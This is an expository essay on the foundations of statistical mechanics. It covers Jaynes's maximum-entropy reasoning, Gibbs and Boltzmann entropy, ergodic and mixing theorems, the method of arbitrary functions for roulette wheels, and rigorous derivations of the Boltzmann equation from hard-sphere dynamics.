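To find the distribution with the largest S, imagine taking a tiny amount 2ε from the probability of a two and giving ε each to the one and the three. The total stays at 1, and the average doesn't change because one and three average two. A small increase in p changes −p ln p at the rate −ln p − 1, so the transfer changes S by

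ε (2 ln p₂ − ln p₁ − ln p₃)

If the bracket were positive, the transfer would increase S. If it were negative, the reverse transfer would. At the maximum it must therefore be zero, which means that p₂/p₁ = p₃/p₂. The same argument works for any three neighbouring faces, so each probability is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number r:

p(k) = rᵏ / (r + r² + r³ + r⁴ + r⁵ + r⁶)

With r = 1 we get a fair die. An average of 4.5 requires r to be about 1.449, which gives these probabilities, as in lecture slides by the Dutch research institute CWI:

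| Spots | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.165 |
| 5 | 0.240 |
| 6 | 0.347 |

S is now 1.61, well above its value for the other two distributions. It is still below the 1.79 of a fair die because knowing the average reduces the uncertainty about the roll.

A counting argument much like Boltzmann's in 1877 also supports this choice. The number of different sequences of N throws that give particular proportions of ones, twos and so on is roughly e^(NS). In a thousand throws, proportions whose S is lower by 0.1 can be produced by about 10⁴³ times fewer sequences. But we can turn these counts into probabilities only if all sequences are equally probable, as they are for a fair die. A die that averages 4.5 over thousands of throws is almost certainly loaded, and the counting argument doesn't show how it is loaded.

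Suppose the die is loaded so that each face is more probable than the one below it by the same amount. The probabilities then run from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six, and the average is again 4.5. In 10,000 throws we would expect about 240 ones, whereas Jaynes's figures would lead us to expect about 540. Anyone who counted the ones would discover that his figures were wrong for this die. Jaynes could accept that, because he offered them only as the best estimate from the average alone.

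### From spots to energy levels

To get from dice to physics, replace the number of spots with energy. For a system with possible energies E₁, E₂ and so on, and a known average energy, the same reasoning gives

p(i) = e^(−βEᵢ) / Z

where Z is the sum of all the exponentials and the average energy fixes β. If the levels are unevenly spaced, we have to transfer probability in different proportions to keep the average constant, but the result has the same form. It is Gibbs's canonical formula, with β equal to 1/Θ, or 1/kT in terms of the temperature T. What Gibbs chose for its simplicity, Jaynes derived from a rule about how to reason. If we know only that the energy lies within a narrow range, maximising the entropy gives equal probabilities to equal volumes of phase space, which is the microcanonical rule.

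Boltzmann's example of seven molecules sharing seven equal units of energy is a good check. Each molecule can have 0, 1, 2 or more units, and the average is 1, so each number of units is half as probable as the one before. A molecule therefore has no energy with probability 50%, one unit with probability 25% and two with probability 12.5%. In Boltzmann's most probable distribution, 0001123, the corresponding shares are 43%, 29% and 14%, which is about as close to those probabilities as seven molecules can get.

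Jaynes claimed that the usual rules are justified in this way "independently of any physical argument", and that they give the best estimates whether or not they agree with experiment. The step from a list of states and an average to a set of probabilities does not need a physical argument, but the list itself comes from physics. Gibbs knew of a case where the list was wrong. Theory gave each molecule of a two-atom gas six degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), but measurements of heat could account for only five. Quantum theory later explained the discrepancy by showing that the two atoms can vibrate against each other only with certain energies. In nitrogen at 27°C, the first step up is about 11.3 times kT. The exponential formula gives e^(−11.3), so only about one molecule in 80,000 vibrates.

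The same formula gives the right answer with the quantum list of states but the wrong one with the classical list, and nobody could have found the right list just by examining their own lack of knowledge. *Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* (2008) makes a similar criticism: whether a statistical model is good enough depends on the true situation and is hard to assess in advance.

### Milk and coffee

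Our ignorance of the molecules does not help to make milk dissolve in coffee, as the philosopher David Albert argued in *Time and Chance* (2000). If it did, telling someone the exact microstate of the cup would interfere with the mixing.

Jaynes (1990) gave the name "Mind Projection Fallacy" to the mistake of treating one's own ideas as real properties of nature, and he thought it was rampant in every field that uses probability. On his view, the motion of the molecules mixes milk into coffee, and the probability only justifies our prediction that the milk will mix. Someone who knows the temperature of the coffee and how much milk is in it can't calculate the path of any molecule. But if nearly all the microstates compatible with this knowledge lead to mixing, they should expect mixing.

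That seems right for predictions. Explanations are harder. Bricmont (2019) asks how the large-scale laws can be objective if we are the ones who assign the probabilities, given that the flow of heat from hot to cold is a perfectly objective fact. Suppose that a café pours a thousand cups of coffee and the milk mixes in every one. Each cup's starting microstate and the laws of motion explain what happened in that cup. But why did none of the thousand start in one of the rare microstates from which the milk stays together? Our ignorance is no help, because we would have been just as ignorant if one of them had. We need to add that real cups start in ordinary microstates, and this is a claim about cups. (Some philosophers think it is explanation enough that nearly all microstates behave alike, and they leave credences out altogether.)

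Jaynes made such a claim himself in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), where he considers the volume of phase space compatible with an experimenter's initial measurements. He writes that on the "subjective" side this volume measures our ignorance of the microstate, while on the "objective" side it measures how much control the experimenter has. When the experiment is repeated, he says, the starting microstate will "vary at random" over the region. This is a prediction about what happens in laboratories, and it would be false if some quirk of the apparatus always set the molecules moving in nearly the same way, however little the experimenter knew about it.

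The reply to Albert also makes the dynamics essential, whereas Boltzmann's counting of states had left them out. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) illustrates this with a loaded die that shows a six with probability 0.25 and each other number with probability 0.15. Six is the most probable result, but after a throw of two, the next throw is still something other than a six three times out of four. Likewise, the coffee needs the motion of its molecules to get from a rare state to a common one.

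### Equal volumes of what?

Laplace's rule for equally possible cases, now known as the principle of indifference, causes problems when applied to quantities that vary continuously. Suppose we know only that a molecule is moving at less than 1,000 metres per second. What is the probability that it is moving at less than 500?

Suppose we know only that a molecule's speed is at most 1,000 metres per second. The probability that it is below 500 then depends on which ranges we treat as equally likely, even though the evidence is the same. If we are indifferent between equal ranges of speed, the probability is 1/2. Energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so a molecule at 500 metres per second has a quarter of the maximum energy, and indifference between equal ranges of energy gives 1/4. If we treat velocity as a point in three-dimensional space and are indifferent between equal volumes,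 the probability is 1/8, because the slower velocities fill a ball with half the radius of the ball that contains all the possible velocities.

Maximising entropy doesn't remove the problem. To apply Shannon's formula to a continuous quantity, we first have to divide it into cells, and the result depends on whether those cells cover equal ranges of speed, equal ranges of energy or equal volumes of velocity space.

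Defenders of the ignorance account usually appeal to Liouville's theorem, which singles out phase-space volume and therefore the answer 1/8. One of this volume's two attractions is that it doesn't depend on our choice of coordinates, as long as we change the momentum to match. Suppose we describe a particle by the cube of its position, q³, instead of by q. Near q = 2, a short interval becomes 12 times longer, because q³ grows at the rate 3q². The matching momentum is p/(3q²), so its interval becomes 12 times shorter and the area of the phase-space cell stays the same. Gibbs proved this for any number of coordinates.

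The other attraction of making probabilities proportional to volume is that the motion conserves volume, so the probabilities stay the same over time. Somebody who has no idea how long a gas has been sitting in its box has no reason to give different probabilities for its microstate at noon and at one o'clock.

Many other choices of probabilities are also stable. If the molecules pass freely through each other and bounce off the walls without losing speed, each keeps its speed forever, so 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 are all equally stable answers. Collisions rule out some of these answers, because individual speeds then change and only the total energy has to stay constant. How many they rule out depends on the details of the motion. Requiring our probabilities to fit the motion already means using a law of nature, which we can't get from having no information.

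*Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* states that a reading of statistical mechanics in Jaynes's manner is appropriate if and only if the starting distribution, which represents having no information, is the Liouville measure in classical physics or its counterpart in quantum physics. Somebody who starts from a different distribution will get wrong predictions even if they reason perfectly. The ignorance account therefore needs a physical premise that ignorance can't provide, although this doesn't refute the account. Boltzmann found the premise in 1877 by checking which cells gave the equilibrium he already knew to be right.

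### Stirring the ink

Gibbs's counterpart of entropy is the average of −ln P over the ensemble. P never changes for any member of an isolated ensemble, so the average never changes either. But when 100 molecules spread from half a box into the whole of it, their entropy is supposed to rise by about 69k.

Gibbs compared this to stirring colour into a liquid. In his example, a wedge making up one quarter of a cylinder of liquid is black, and the rest is white. The liquid turns about the cylinder's axis, at different speeds at different distances from the centre. The black wedge winds into a spiral whose ribbons get thinner until the whole liquid looks evenly grey.

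To measure the mixing, give black liquid a density of 1 and white liquid a density of 0, and average the square of the density. The average starts at 1/4. If the colour were perfectly mixed, the density would be 1/4 everywhere and the average would be 1/16. But after any finite amount of stirring, each point is still either black or white, so the average remains 1/4. It falls towards 1/16 only if we divide the space into small fixed cells and record only the fraction of black in each. Gibbs thought the question whether the liquid is really mixed was "largely one of language and definition".

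Physicists call this use of cells coarse-graining. Applied to phase space, it makes the ensemble's entropy rise, but critics object that the rise comes from throwing information away. With smaller cells, the entropy takes longer to rise. Coarse-graining also doesn't explain why entropy rises towards the future, because, as Gibbs pointed out, an ensemble usually also looks more evenly spread when traced back far enough into the past.

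Jaynes agreed with these critics. In his 1965 paper he dismissed coarse-graining as artificial and without physical significance, and argued that the constant entropy of the ensemble is exactly what one needs to prove the second law.

His proof starts with a system in equilibrium, so the canonical distribution represents it and the ensemble's entropy equals the measured entropy. Next somebody moves a piston or changes a magnetic field, without letting heat in or out, and the ensemble's entropy stays constant. The system then settles into a new equilibrium, where the measured entropy is the largest that any ensemble with the new average energy can have. The ensemble that evolved from the original one also has this average energy, provided it predicts the energy correctly, so its entropy can't be larger. Since its entropy still equals the initial measured entropy, the measured entropy has gone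 up or stayed the same.

Molecular motion preserves phase-space volume. Let the microstates with all 100 molecules in the left half of the box fill one unit of that volume. After we remove the partition, the microstates that could result still fill one unit, stretched into long thin threads, while the macrostate "gas throughout the box" fills 2¹⁰⁰ units. Suppose a machine were meant to always return the gas from the whole box to the left half, without changing its energy or affecting anything else. It would have to fit 2¹⁰⁰ units into one, so it could work for at most one starting microstate in 2¹⁰⁰. Jaynes concluded that the second law is a condition on which processes are *reproducible*.

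This is an advance on coarse-graining, and the engineer's problem doesn't depend on what anybody believes. We still lose some information at the end, when we replace the threads with the whole macrostate and forget that the gas was once on the left. Jaynes defended this step by arguing that the threads and the whole macrostate give the same predictions for pressure, volume and temperature, the only quantities that the measured entropy depends on. But someone who can exploit the forgotten history, as in spin-echo experiments, can make a system do things that the usual second law would forbid. Jaynes therefore restricted the law to systems that start in complete equilibrium.

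The proof leaves two things unexplained. First, it assumes that the system settles into a new equilibrium, without showing that it will or how long that takes. Second, the asymmetry between past and future comes from assigning the canonical distribution at the start of the experiment. If we assigned it at the end and followed the ensemble backwards, the same steps would show that the entropy had been higher before. We have a good reason to assign it at the start, because experimenters prepare the beginnings of experiments and not the ends, but that is a fact about the world that the proof doesn't explain. Gibbs had noticed a similar asymmetry, writing that we can often work out the probabilities of later events from those of earlier ones but can rarely do the reverse.

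Others think the whole difficulty comes from defining entropy for an ensemble. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) point out that Gibbs's entropy belongs to a probability distribution, whereas Boltzmann's belongs to an individual system, since each microstate lies in a macrostate with a definite volume. The two entropies agree very closely in equilibrium, but Goldstein and colleagues argue that only Boltzmann's matches thermodynamic entropy outside equilibrium. When the 100 molecules spread out, the actual microstate moves from a macrostate with a volume of one unit into far larger ones, so the entropy k log W rises without anyone discarding information.

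On this point, Jaynes's paper is closer to Goldstein and colleagues than its reputation as an attack on Boltzmann suggests. Jaynes criticised the entropy derived from Boltzmann's H. That entropy considers one molecule at a time, so it leaves out the forces between molecules and is wrong for any gas or liquid in which those forces matter. He kept k log W, and even proposed it as a general definition of entropy for systems far from equilibrium.

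### Whose ignorance?

Jaynes called entropy "anthropomorphic" because it depends on which variables we use to describe a system. His example was a crystal of Rochelle salt, which responds electrically when deformed. We might control its temperature and pressure in one set of experiments, and its temperature, strain and electric polarisation in another. The crystal has a different entropy for each set of variables.

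But this isn't ignorance, because a person who knew the position of every atom in the crystal would calculate the same values for both entropies as everyone else. Boltzmann's entropy also depends on which microstates we group together as looking alike. The size of a macrostate is a fact once we have chosen the variables that define it, just as the population of a city is a fact once we have decided its boundaries.

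People who take probabilities to express ignorance disagree about how much those probabilities depend on the person assigning them. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* distinguishes objective from subjective versions of the view. Jaynes held an objective version, on which everybody with the same information should assign the same probabilities. On a subjective version, two people can reasonably disagree even when they have the same evidence. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) describes subjective Bayesians as accepting that someone may change their beliefs through introspection or even revelation, which would be hard to justify when calculating a physical quantity such as the pressure of steam.

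The question is still debated. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* contrasts the subjectivist reading with an objectivist one, on which each well-defined event has a single correct probability that nobody can observe directly. In physics, people do seem to discover probabilities and to be wrong about them. Uffink wrote a chapter on subjective probability in statistical physics for the 2011 volume *Probabilities in Physics*, which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes as a survey of developments in the history of statistical mechanics. The history suggests that people disagree partly because the formulas of Boltzmann and Gibbs remained in use through several changes in what the probabilities were taken to mean.

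The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the best-known subjectivist explanation of why people agree. Suppose you think the order of heads and tails in a series of coin tosses doesn't matter, so you give the same credence to any two equally long series with the same number of heads. De Finetti proved that if you think this about series of any length, your credences will be the same as if you believed in a fixed but unknown chance of heads and were learning what it is.

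For example, suppose Ann assigns credences as if a bent coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, with the two equally likely. Bob assigns his as if he were 90% sure that it is 30%. Before any tosses, Ann gives heads a probability of 0.50 and Bob gives it 0.34. After seven heads in ten tosses, Ann is at 0.69 and Bob at 0.61. After 70 heads in 100, both are at 0.70 to many decimal places. On de Finetti's view, they have come to agree without discovering a chance that exists in the coin. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, an essay for readers of the web forum LessWrong, argues along these lines that chance is a feature of belief.

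The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised a problem for the idea in a 2025 blog post. If a series of tosses alternates perfectly between heads and tails, most people would expect the pattern to continue. They wouldn't expect alternation after a jumbled series with the same numbers of heads and tails. So the order matters to them, and de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply. Schwarz thinks any reasonable person's credence is a mixture that gives some weight to a stable chance process, some to a deterministic one, and some to a process in which each result depends on the last. If so, people seem to need the idea of chance before they can form the beliefs that were supposed to replace it, though Schwarz goes on to look for a way round this.

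A gas poses a further problem, because nobody ever sees its microstate. Ann and Bob came to agree by watching the coin, but two physicists who start with different credences about the molecules have no record of past microstates to compare them with. If they agree about what a pressure gauge will show, it must be for some other reason. Myrvold (2011), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, also calls his "almost objective" probabilities "epistemic chances", which combine facts about reasonable belief with facts about physics. The physics matters because the motion of the molecules can turn quite different credences about the start of an experiment into nearly the same credences about its outcome.

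## How much of the probability can be derived from deterministic motion?

Under a deterministic law, a single starting point gives every outcome a probability of 1 or 0. To derive a probability like 2⁻¹⁰⁰, we have to assume something more, such as an endless stretch of time or a spread of possible starting points. Nobody has found a way to do without such an assumption, but since the 1880s philosophers and mathematicians have found that it can be surprisingly weak, because some kinds of motion turn almost any spread of starting points into the same probabilities for the outcome.

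### Averages over endless time

In 1868 Boltzmann used the ergodic hypothesis to equate the fraction of time a gas spends in a region of phase space with that region's share of the volume. The hypothesis is false in its original form, but in 1931 and 1932 the mathematicians George Birkhoff and John von Neumann published proofs of a theorem that requires a much weaker assumption.

Take any quantity A that depends on the microstate, such as the number of molecules in the left half of the box, and average it over a longer and longer stretch of the gas's history. The ergodic theorem guarantees that for almost all starting microstates this average settles to a definite value. For an ergodic system, the value is also the average of A over the whole available phase space:

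(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ A(xₜ) dt → ∫ A(x) dμ(x) as T → ∞

Here xₜ is the microstate at time t, and μ is the Liouville measure, scaled so that its total is 1. "Almost all" means all except a set of zero volume. A system is ergodic if we can't divide its available phase space into two regions of nonzero volume so that no trajectory crosses from one to the other.

Let A be 1 when all 100 molecules are in the left half of the container and 0 otherwise. The left side of the equation is then the fraction of time that the gas spends in this condition, and the right side is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the gas is ergodic, mechanics fixes this fraction for almost every initial state.

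A gas whose molecules pass freely through each other isn't ergodic. Each molecule keeps its speed, so the microstates in which the first molecule is slow form a region that no trajectory leaves. Collisions may let trajectories leave such regions, but this is very hard to prove. Uffink recounts that Yakov Sinai announced in 1963 that a gas of any number of hard spheres is ergodic, and that many books repeated this as fact. Sinai never published a full proof, and in 1987 he and Nikolai Chernov called the announcement "immature". Simányi's *Unconditional Proof of the Boltzmann-Sinai Ergodic Hypothesis* (2008) gives a proof that works up from two balls to any number. *What mathematical billiards teach us about statistical physics?* (2020) still discusses what would follow "if the hypothesis is true".

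If the spheres are ergodic, that solves one problem for the ignorance account, namely that it allowed too many stable choices of probabilities. In an ergodic gas of fixed energy, phase-space volume is the only stable choice, apart from distributions that put some of their probability on sets of zero volume.

The theorem is less useful for explaining what gases do in laboratories, because it concerns infinite time and sets no limit on how far an average over an hour or a year may differ from the infinite-time average. Measuring 2⁻¹⁰⁰ as a fraction of time would take many billions of years, but a gas released from half a box spreads almost at once. A system can also be ergodic without ever reaching equilibrium. A weight on a spring, for example, follows a single loop in phase space. It visits every microstate of its energy, and its time averages agree with the theorem, but it never stops oscillating.

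We also need a reason to ignore the exceptions. Suppose that every molecule moves at right angles to the same pair of walls, along a line of its own. The molecules will bounce back and forth forever without meeting, and the gas will never explore the rest of its phase space. The set of such microstates has zero volume, but this gives it zero probability only if we measure probability by volume, which is what we were trying to justify. Uffink therefore calls the theorem's support for the Liouville measure "self-congratulating". A set of zero volume can also be large in another sense, as a perfectly flat sheet contains as many points as the room it hangs in.

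### Small differences that grow

Many systems show sensitive dependence on initial conditions. However close two starting points are, their futures typically diverge until they are no more alike than if the starting points had been far apart.

Small differences in the motion of colliding molecules grow very quickly. A molecule of air travels about 200 times its own diameter between collisions. A tiny change in its direction therefore shifts the point where it hits the next molecule, and because molecules are so small, its direction after the collision changes by at least 200 times as much. A change of a billionth of a radian grows into a completely different direction in about four collisions, which take less than a billionth of a second.

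Deterministic motion that is very sensitive to its starting point can look exactly like chance. For example, we can take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole-number part, and repeat. We write "heads" when the number is below 1/2 and "tails" otherwise. Starting from 0.3, we get 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, or heads, tails, heads, heads, tails. A difference of one billionth between two starting numbers grows to the size of the whole range in about 30 steps. If the starting number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, every sequence of n results has probability exactly 2⁻ⁿ, as with a fair coin.

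All the randomness in this example was in the starting number. Written in binary, 0.3 begins 0.01001, and doubling shifts the digits one place to the left, so each step gives the next digit. Starting from 1/3 produces heads, tails, heads, tails forever. Sensitive dependence makes tiny details of the starting point matter, but it doesn't determine how those details are distributed.

In the theory of gases, the property that corresponds most closely to stirring is called mixing. Let A and B be any two regions of phase space, and let Aₜ be the region that A's microstates have reached after a time t. The motion is mixing if

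μ(Aₜ ∩ B) → μ(A) μ(B) as t → ∞

where Aₜ ∩ B is the part of B that Aₜ covers. If A takes up 1% of phase space, its microstates eventually take up 1% of every other region as well, like the black wedge in Gibbs's stirred liquid. It follows that an ensemble with any starting density at all approaches the uniform one that the statistical postulate recommends. This doesn't contradict Poincaré's recurrence theorem, because the microstates return at different times and the ensemble as a whole stays spread out.

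This is a better result than the ergodic theorem, since it shows a whole ensemble approaching equilibrium. But it doesn't establish how long that takes. The ensemble also approaches equilibrium if we follow it backwards in time, so mixing can't explain why entropy rises only towards the future. And the ensemble must start with a density, which excludes ensembles concentrated on sets of zero volume.

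### A wheel with narrow sectors

In 1899 Poincaré asked, "How shall we know that two possible cases are equally probable?" (quoted in *Poincaré's Odds*, 2012). Laplace's definition had left this question unanswered. Poincaré found an answer for a wheel with narrow red and black sectors. According to *On error operators related to the arbitrary functions principle* (2013), the German philosopher Johannes von Kries had the basic idea earlier, but without a precise proof.

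Suppose a wheel has alternating red and black sectors of equal width. A croupier spins it, and when it stops, a fixed pointer shows the result. The starting speed determines how many sectors pass the pointer. If the pointer starts at the edge of a red sector that is about to pass it, the result is red after an even number of complete sectors and black after an odd number. We don't know how the croupier's starting speeds are distributed, but we can represent the distribution by an arbitrary function, which is why this is called the method of arbitrary functions.

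Let p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that 0, 1, 2 and so on sectors go past. Then

P(red) − P(black) = p₀ − p₁ + p₂ − p₃ + …

If these probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall, neighbouring terms nearly cancel on each side of the peak, and the whole sum can't be larger than the largest single probability, M. The probability of red is therefore within M/2 of one half. If the likeliest number of sectors has a probability of 1%, red has a probability between 49.5% and 50.5%, whatever the exact shape of the curve. Narrower sectors make M smaller. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, describes the limit in which the number of sectors goes to infinity and the probability of red goes to exactly one half, however the wheel spins and slows.

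This avoids the worst problem with the principle of indifference, which is that it gives different answers when applied to speed and to energy. Suppose friction slows the wheel steadily, so the number of sectors that pass the pointer is proportional to the starting energy, and the fastest possible spin takes 1,000 sectors past it. Ann thinks all speeds up to the maximum are equally likely, while Bob thinks all energies are. They assign very different probabilities to a slow spin but nearly the same probability to red, about 51% for Ann and 50% for Bob.

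In a paper published in 1918, Smoluchowski argued along these lines that chance can have an objective meaning in a deterministic world. In the 1930s the mathematician Eberhard Hopf extended the method to other mechanical systems and connected it with mixing. A wheel to which the method applies can still be partly predictable. *Predicting the outcome of roulette* (2012) describes schemes for predicting where the ball will land, and confirms that a tilt of 0.2° is more than enough to stop the ball from dropping off a large part of the rim. Someone who can time the spin has better odds than one half, so the probability is reducible.

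The method also fails for some distributions of speeds. A skilled croupier or a precise machine could produce only speeds that lead to red. The curve would then have many narrow spikes instead of one broad hump, and the probability of red would be 1. Hopf pointed out that the method works even for a spiky curve if the wheel spins fast enough, because the sectors go by so quickly that each spike covers many of them. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, replies that people spin real wheels at ordinary speeds, so what would happen at unlimited speeds is irrelevant.

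### Actual spins or reasonable beliefs

So mechanics accounts for nearly all of the probability of one half, and a smooth distribution of speeds accounts for the rest. Strevens and Myrvold disagree about what this distribution is.

Strevens wants to define the probability of red without assuming any other probabilities. He calls a process microconstant if, in any small range of starting conditions, the same proportion leads to a given result, and he calls that proportion the strike ratio. For red it is 1/2 on the ordinary wheel, and it would be 1/3 if only a third of each small stretch of the rim were red. On his definition, red has a probability equal to its strike ratio if the wheel is microconstant and the *actual* speeds in nearly all long series of spins are smoothly distributed. These distributions are facts about how often people have spun wheels at different speeds.

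If we defined the probability of red as how often red comes up, it could reflect a coincidence. Strevens imagines a universe in which people draw 10,000 times from an urn of half red and half white balls, and 90% of the draws happen to be red. A simple frequency theory would give a red draw a probability of 90%, although another 500 draws would probably yield about half red balls. He also imagines a country where 20 of the 200 presidents in its history are called James. The theory would give a future president a 10% probability of being called James, although nothing about how the country elects its presidents favours that proportion. A wheel's strike ratio, by contrast, depends on how the wheel is built, so we can also use it to judge what to expect from spins that nobody has made.

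To explain why red comes up about 50 times in most series of 100 spins, Strevens also needs the results to be independent. This requires the joint distribution of the 100 speeds to be smooth, but the speeds don't have to be independent. Suppose a croupier who has just spun fast tends to spin fast again. The possible speeds of the next spin may still correspond to a range of several hundred sectors, so the last result barely helps to predict the next one.

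A critical review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of Strevens's later book, *Tychomancy*, objects that he doesn't prove that microconstancy and smoothness together give the strike ratio. The argument from neighbouring terms proves this for a wheel and a single-peaked curve, so the objection isn't serious in that simple case. The review also doubts that people reason this way when they look at a well-balanced wheel and judge that red has a probability of about one half. That seems a fair point about psychology, but Strevens's definition could be right even if nobody has it in mind. A more important limitation is that the smoothness of the actual speeds is a further fact about the world, which the mechanics of the wheel doesn't explain.

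Myrvold (2010) starts from beliefs instead. *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances* develops a suggestion by the statistician Leonard Savage into a concept of chance compatible with deterministic laws. Ann and Bob have different credences about the wheel's starting speed, but the wheel's motion gives them nearly the same credence in red, and this shared value is an epistemic chance. *Beyond Chance and Credence* (Myrvold 2021) applies the approach more widely in physics, where people usually recognise only two meanings of "probability", one objective and one about belief.

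Robertson and Franklin (2024), in *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*, a review of Myrvold's book, explain why a mixed concept of probability is attractive. The probabilities of statistical mechanics seem to be about our knowledge, since someone who knew every position and momentum wouldn't need them. But they work for everything from steam engines to stars, which suggests that they don't depend on us. On Myrvold's account, the physics removes the differences between people's beliefs, so physicists can disagree about the molecules and still agree about the reading on a pressure gauge.

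The approach requires a standard for which credences are reasonable. A person could be certain that the molecules are in one of the rare microstates from which a gas returns to half of its box, and the motion would not make this person's credences agree with anyone else's. Myrvold has to exclude such credences. There is a good argument for doing so, since the rare microstates form extremely thin threads in phase space, and nobody could have evidence that distinguishes them from the microstates right beside them. But this is a claim about good reasoning, and we can't derive it from mechanics. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, accepts this and builds deterministic chances from reasonable credences and some weak assumptions about what is reasonable.

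The two accounts give different answers if a croupier has secretly learned to spin only at speeds that produce red. Anyone who doesn't know this should still have a credence of about one half in red, and for Myrvold that is enough for an epistemic chance of one half relative to what they know. For Strevens, that croupier's spins have no such probability, because the actual speeds aren't smoothly distributed. Myrvold's account fits how people ought to bet, but Strevens's better explains why real wheels produce red about half the time.

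### Hard spheres and the Boltzmann equation

For a gas, the best test of how much we can derive from mechanics is the Boltzmann equation. Suppose we know the exact microstate of a gas of hard spheres. We can count how many spheres have each position and velocity, and use the Boltzmann equation to calculate how this distribution will change. Or we can let the spheres move and collide according to Newton's laws and count them again later. The test is whether the two methods agree.

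In 1975 the mathematician Oscar Lanford proved that the Boltzmann equation agrees with the molecules' deterministic motion for nearly all microstates, although only for a short time and in a particular limit. It can't agree for every microstate, because it fails for Loschmidt's reversed gas.

In Lanford's limit, the number N of spheres grows and their diameter d shrinks so that Nd² stays constant. If there are 100 times as many spheres, each has a tenth of the diameter. Each sphere still collides as often as before, but the spheres together fill only a tenth as much of the box. The theorem therefore applies to very thin gases, in which three spheres almost never meet at once.

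Lanford proved that, among all microstates whose counts closely match a starting distribution f₀, the share by volume whose later counts follow the Boltzmann equation approaches 100% in the limit. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* that this result shows reversible mechanics doesn't contradict Boltzmann's irreversible equation.

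Lanford's proof also removed a weakness in Boltzmann's, which needed the collision assumption to hold at every moment. Lanford required the spheres to be independent only at the start, and showed that enough of this independence remains. In such a thin gas, two spheres about to collide have almost certainly never affected each other, even indirectly through other spheres, so their velocities are still unrelated.

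Uffink estimates that Lanford's proof covers only about two fifths of the average time between a sphere's collisions. For a molecule of ordinary air, that would be about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds. A good share of the spheres have already collided by then, so the result isn't trivial, but the proof covers far too short a time to explain how smoke fills a room.

The limit came from the method of proof. Lanford added up the contributions of all possible collision histories, and his proof that the sum is finite works only for short times. Bodineau and colleagues compare this, with some exaggeration, to solving the equation df/dt = f². If f starts at 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. In the Boltzmann equation, collisions that add spheres with a given velocity largely cancel those that remove them, but Lanford's estimates couldn't use this cancellation.

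### Past the first collision

It took nearly fifty years to remove this limit. Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, proved that the spheres follow the Boltzmann equation for as long as the equation has a well-behaved solution. They divided the time into many short steps. The spheres are no longer quite independent after the first step, so Lanford's theorem can't simply be applied again at each one. They therefore separated the part of the distribution in which the spheres are independent from the part in which they are correlated. They compared the independent part directly with the Boltzmann equation, and showed that the correlated part stays negligible by tracking the full history of collisions back to the start.

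Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, extended the result to a periodic box, where a sphere that leaves through one side comes back through the opposite one. This was harder because a given number of spheres in open space can collide only a limited number of times before they fly apart, while in a periodic box they can keep colliding forever. The paper also derives standard equations of fluid flow, a goal that the mathematician David Hilbert set in 1900.

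Two further results appeared in the autumn of 2026. In *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*, Deng, Jiang and Wu replaced hard spheres with particles that repel each other smoothly over a short distance. They also describe a preprint, released by OpenAI on 6 October, that proves a similar result in three dimensions for a class of forces that can include attraction. This is closer to real molecules, which attract each other weakly when they aren't touching. Early in 2026, Bodineau and colleagues had described the problem as fully open for forces that never quite vanish with distance.

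These theorems describe a limit in which the particles become infinitely small, so applying them to an actual gas requires some care. For particles of a fixed diameter ε, the time the 2024 proof can cover grows only like log |log ε|, or a power of it, as ε shrinks. The value of log |log ε| is about 3 for ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and only about 5.4 for ε = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Deng and colleagues think better proofs will cover longer times.

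All the probability in these theorems enters at the start. The spheres move deterministically, but their starting microstate is random, with a probability density proportional to

f₀(z₁) × f₀(z₂) × … × f₀(z_N)

where z₁ is the position and velocity of the first sphere, and so on. The density is zero if any two spheres overlap. In other words, each sphere gets its position and velocity independently of all the others, except that no two can be in the same place. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that Boltzmann could already derive his equation from Newton's laws if the particles move more or less independently. Deng and colleagues need to assume this at only one moment.

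The function f₀ can have almost any smooth shape, like the distribution of speeds for the wheel. But independence is a real restriction, because it rules out Loschmidt's reversed gas, which can have the same f₀ as an ordinary one. The proofs are equally valid whether we read the product as a reasonable credence, a claim about how gases turn out when people prepare them repeatedly, or a description of which microstates take up most of the volume.

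Lanford's theorem doesn't explain the direction of time, because, as Uffink notes, it works equally well backwards. If the spheres are independent at noon, the Boltzmann equation holds shortly after noon, and the time-reversed equation holds shortly before. As with Jaynes's proof of the second law, we have to make the assumption at the beginning of an experiment to get the right answer.

### Disturbances from outside

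The hard spheres in these theorems are completely isolated, but no real gas is. Molecules in the walls jostle it, light passes through it, and every moving body nearby pulls on it slightly. Some physicists have proposed that a gas behaves randomly because of these disturbances. Uffink lists outside influence, combined with sensitive dynamics, among the ingredients of statistical mechanics that some consider essential and others superfluous.

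Tiny disturbances matter to the microstate. If each collision multiplies a change in direction by 200, a change of one part in 10⁵⁰ affects a molecule's whole path after about 22 collisions, or roughly three billionths of a second. This makes Loschmidt's reversed gas practically impossible. Even if somebody reversed every velocity perfectly, the slightest outside influence would soon stop the molecules from retracing their paths.

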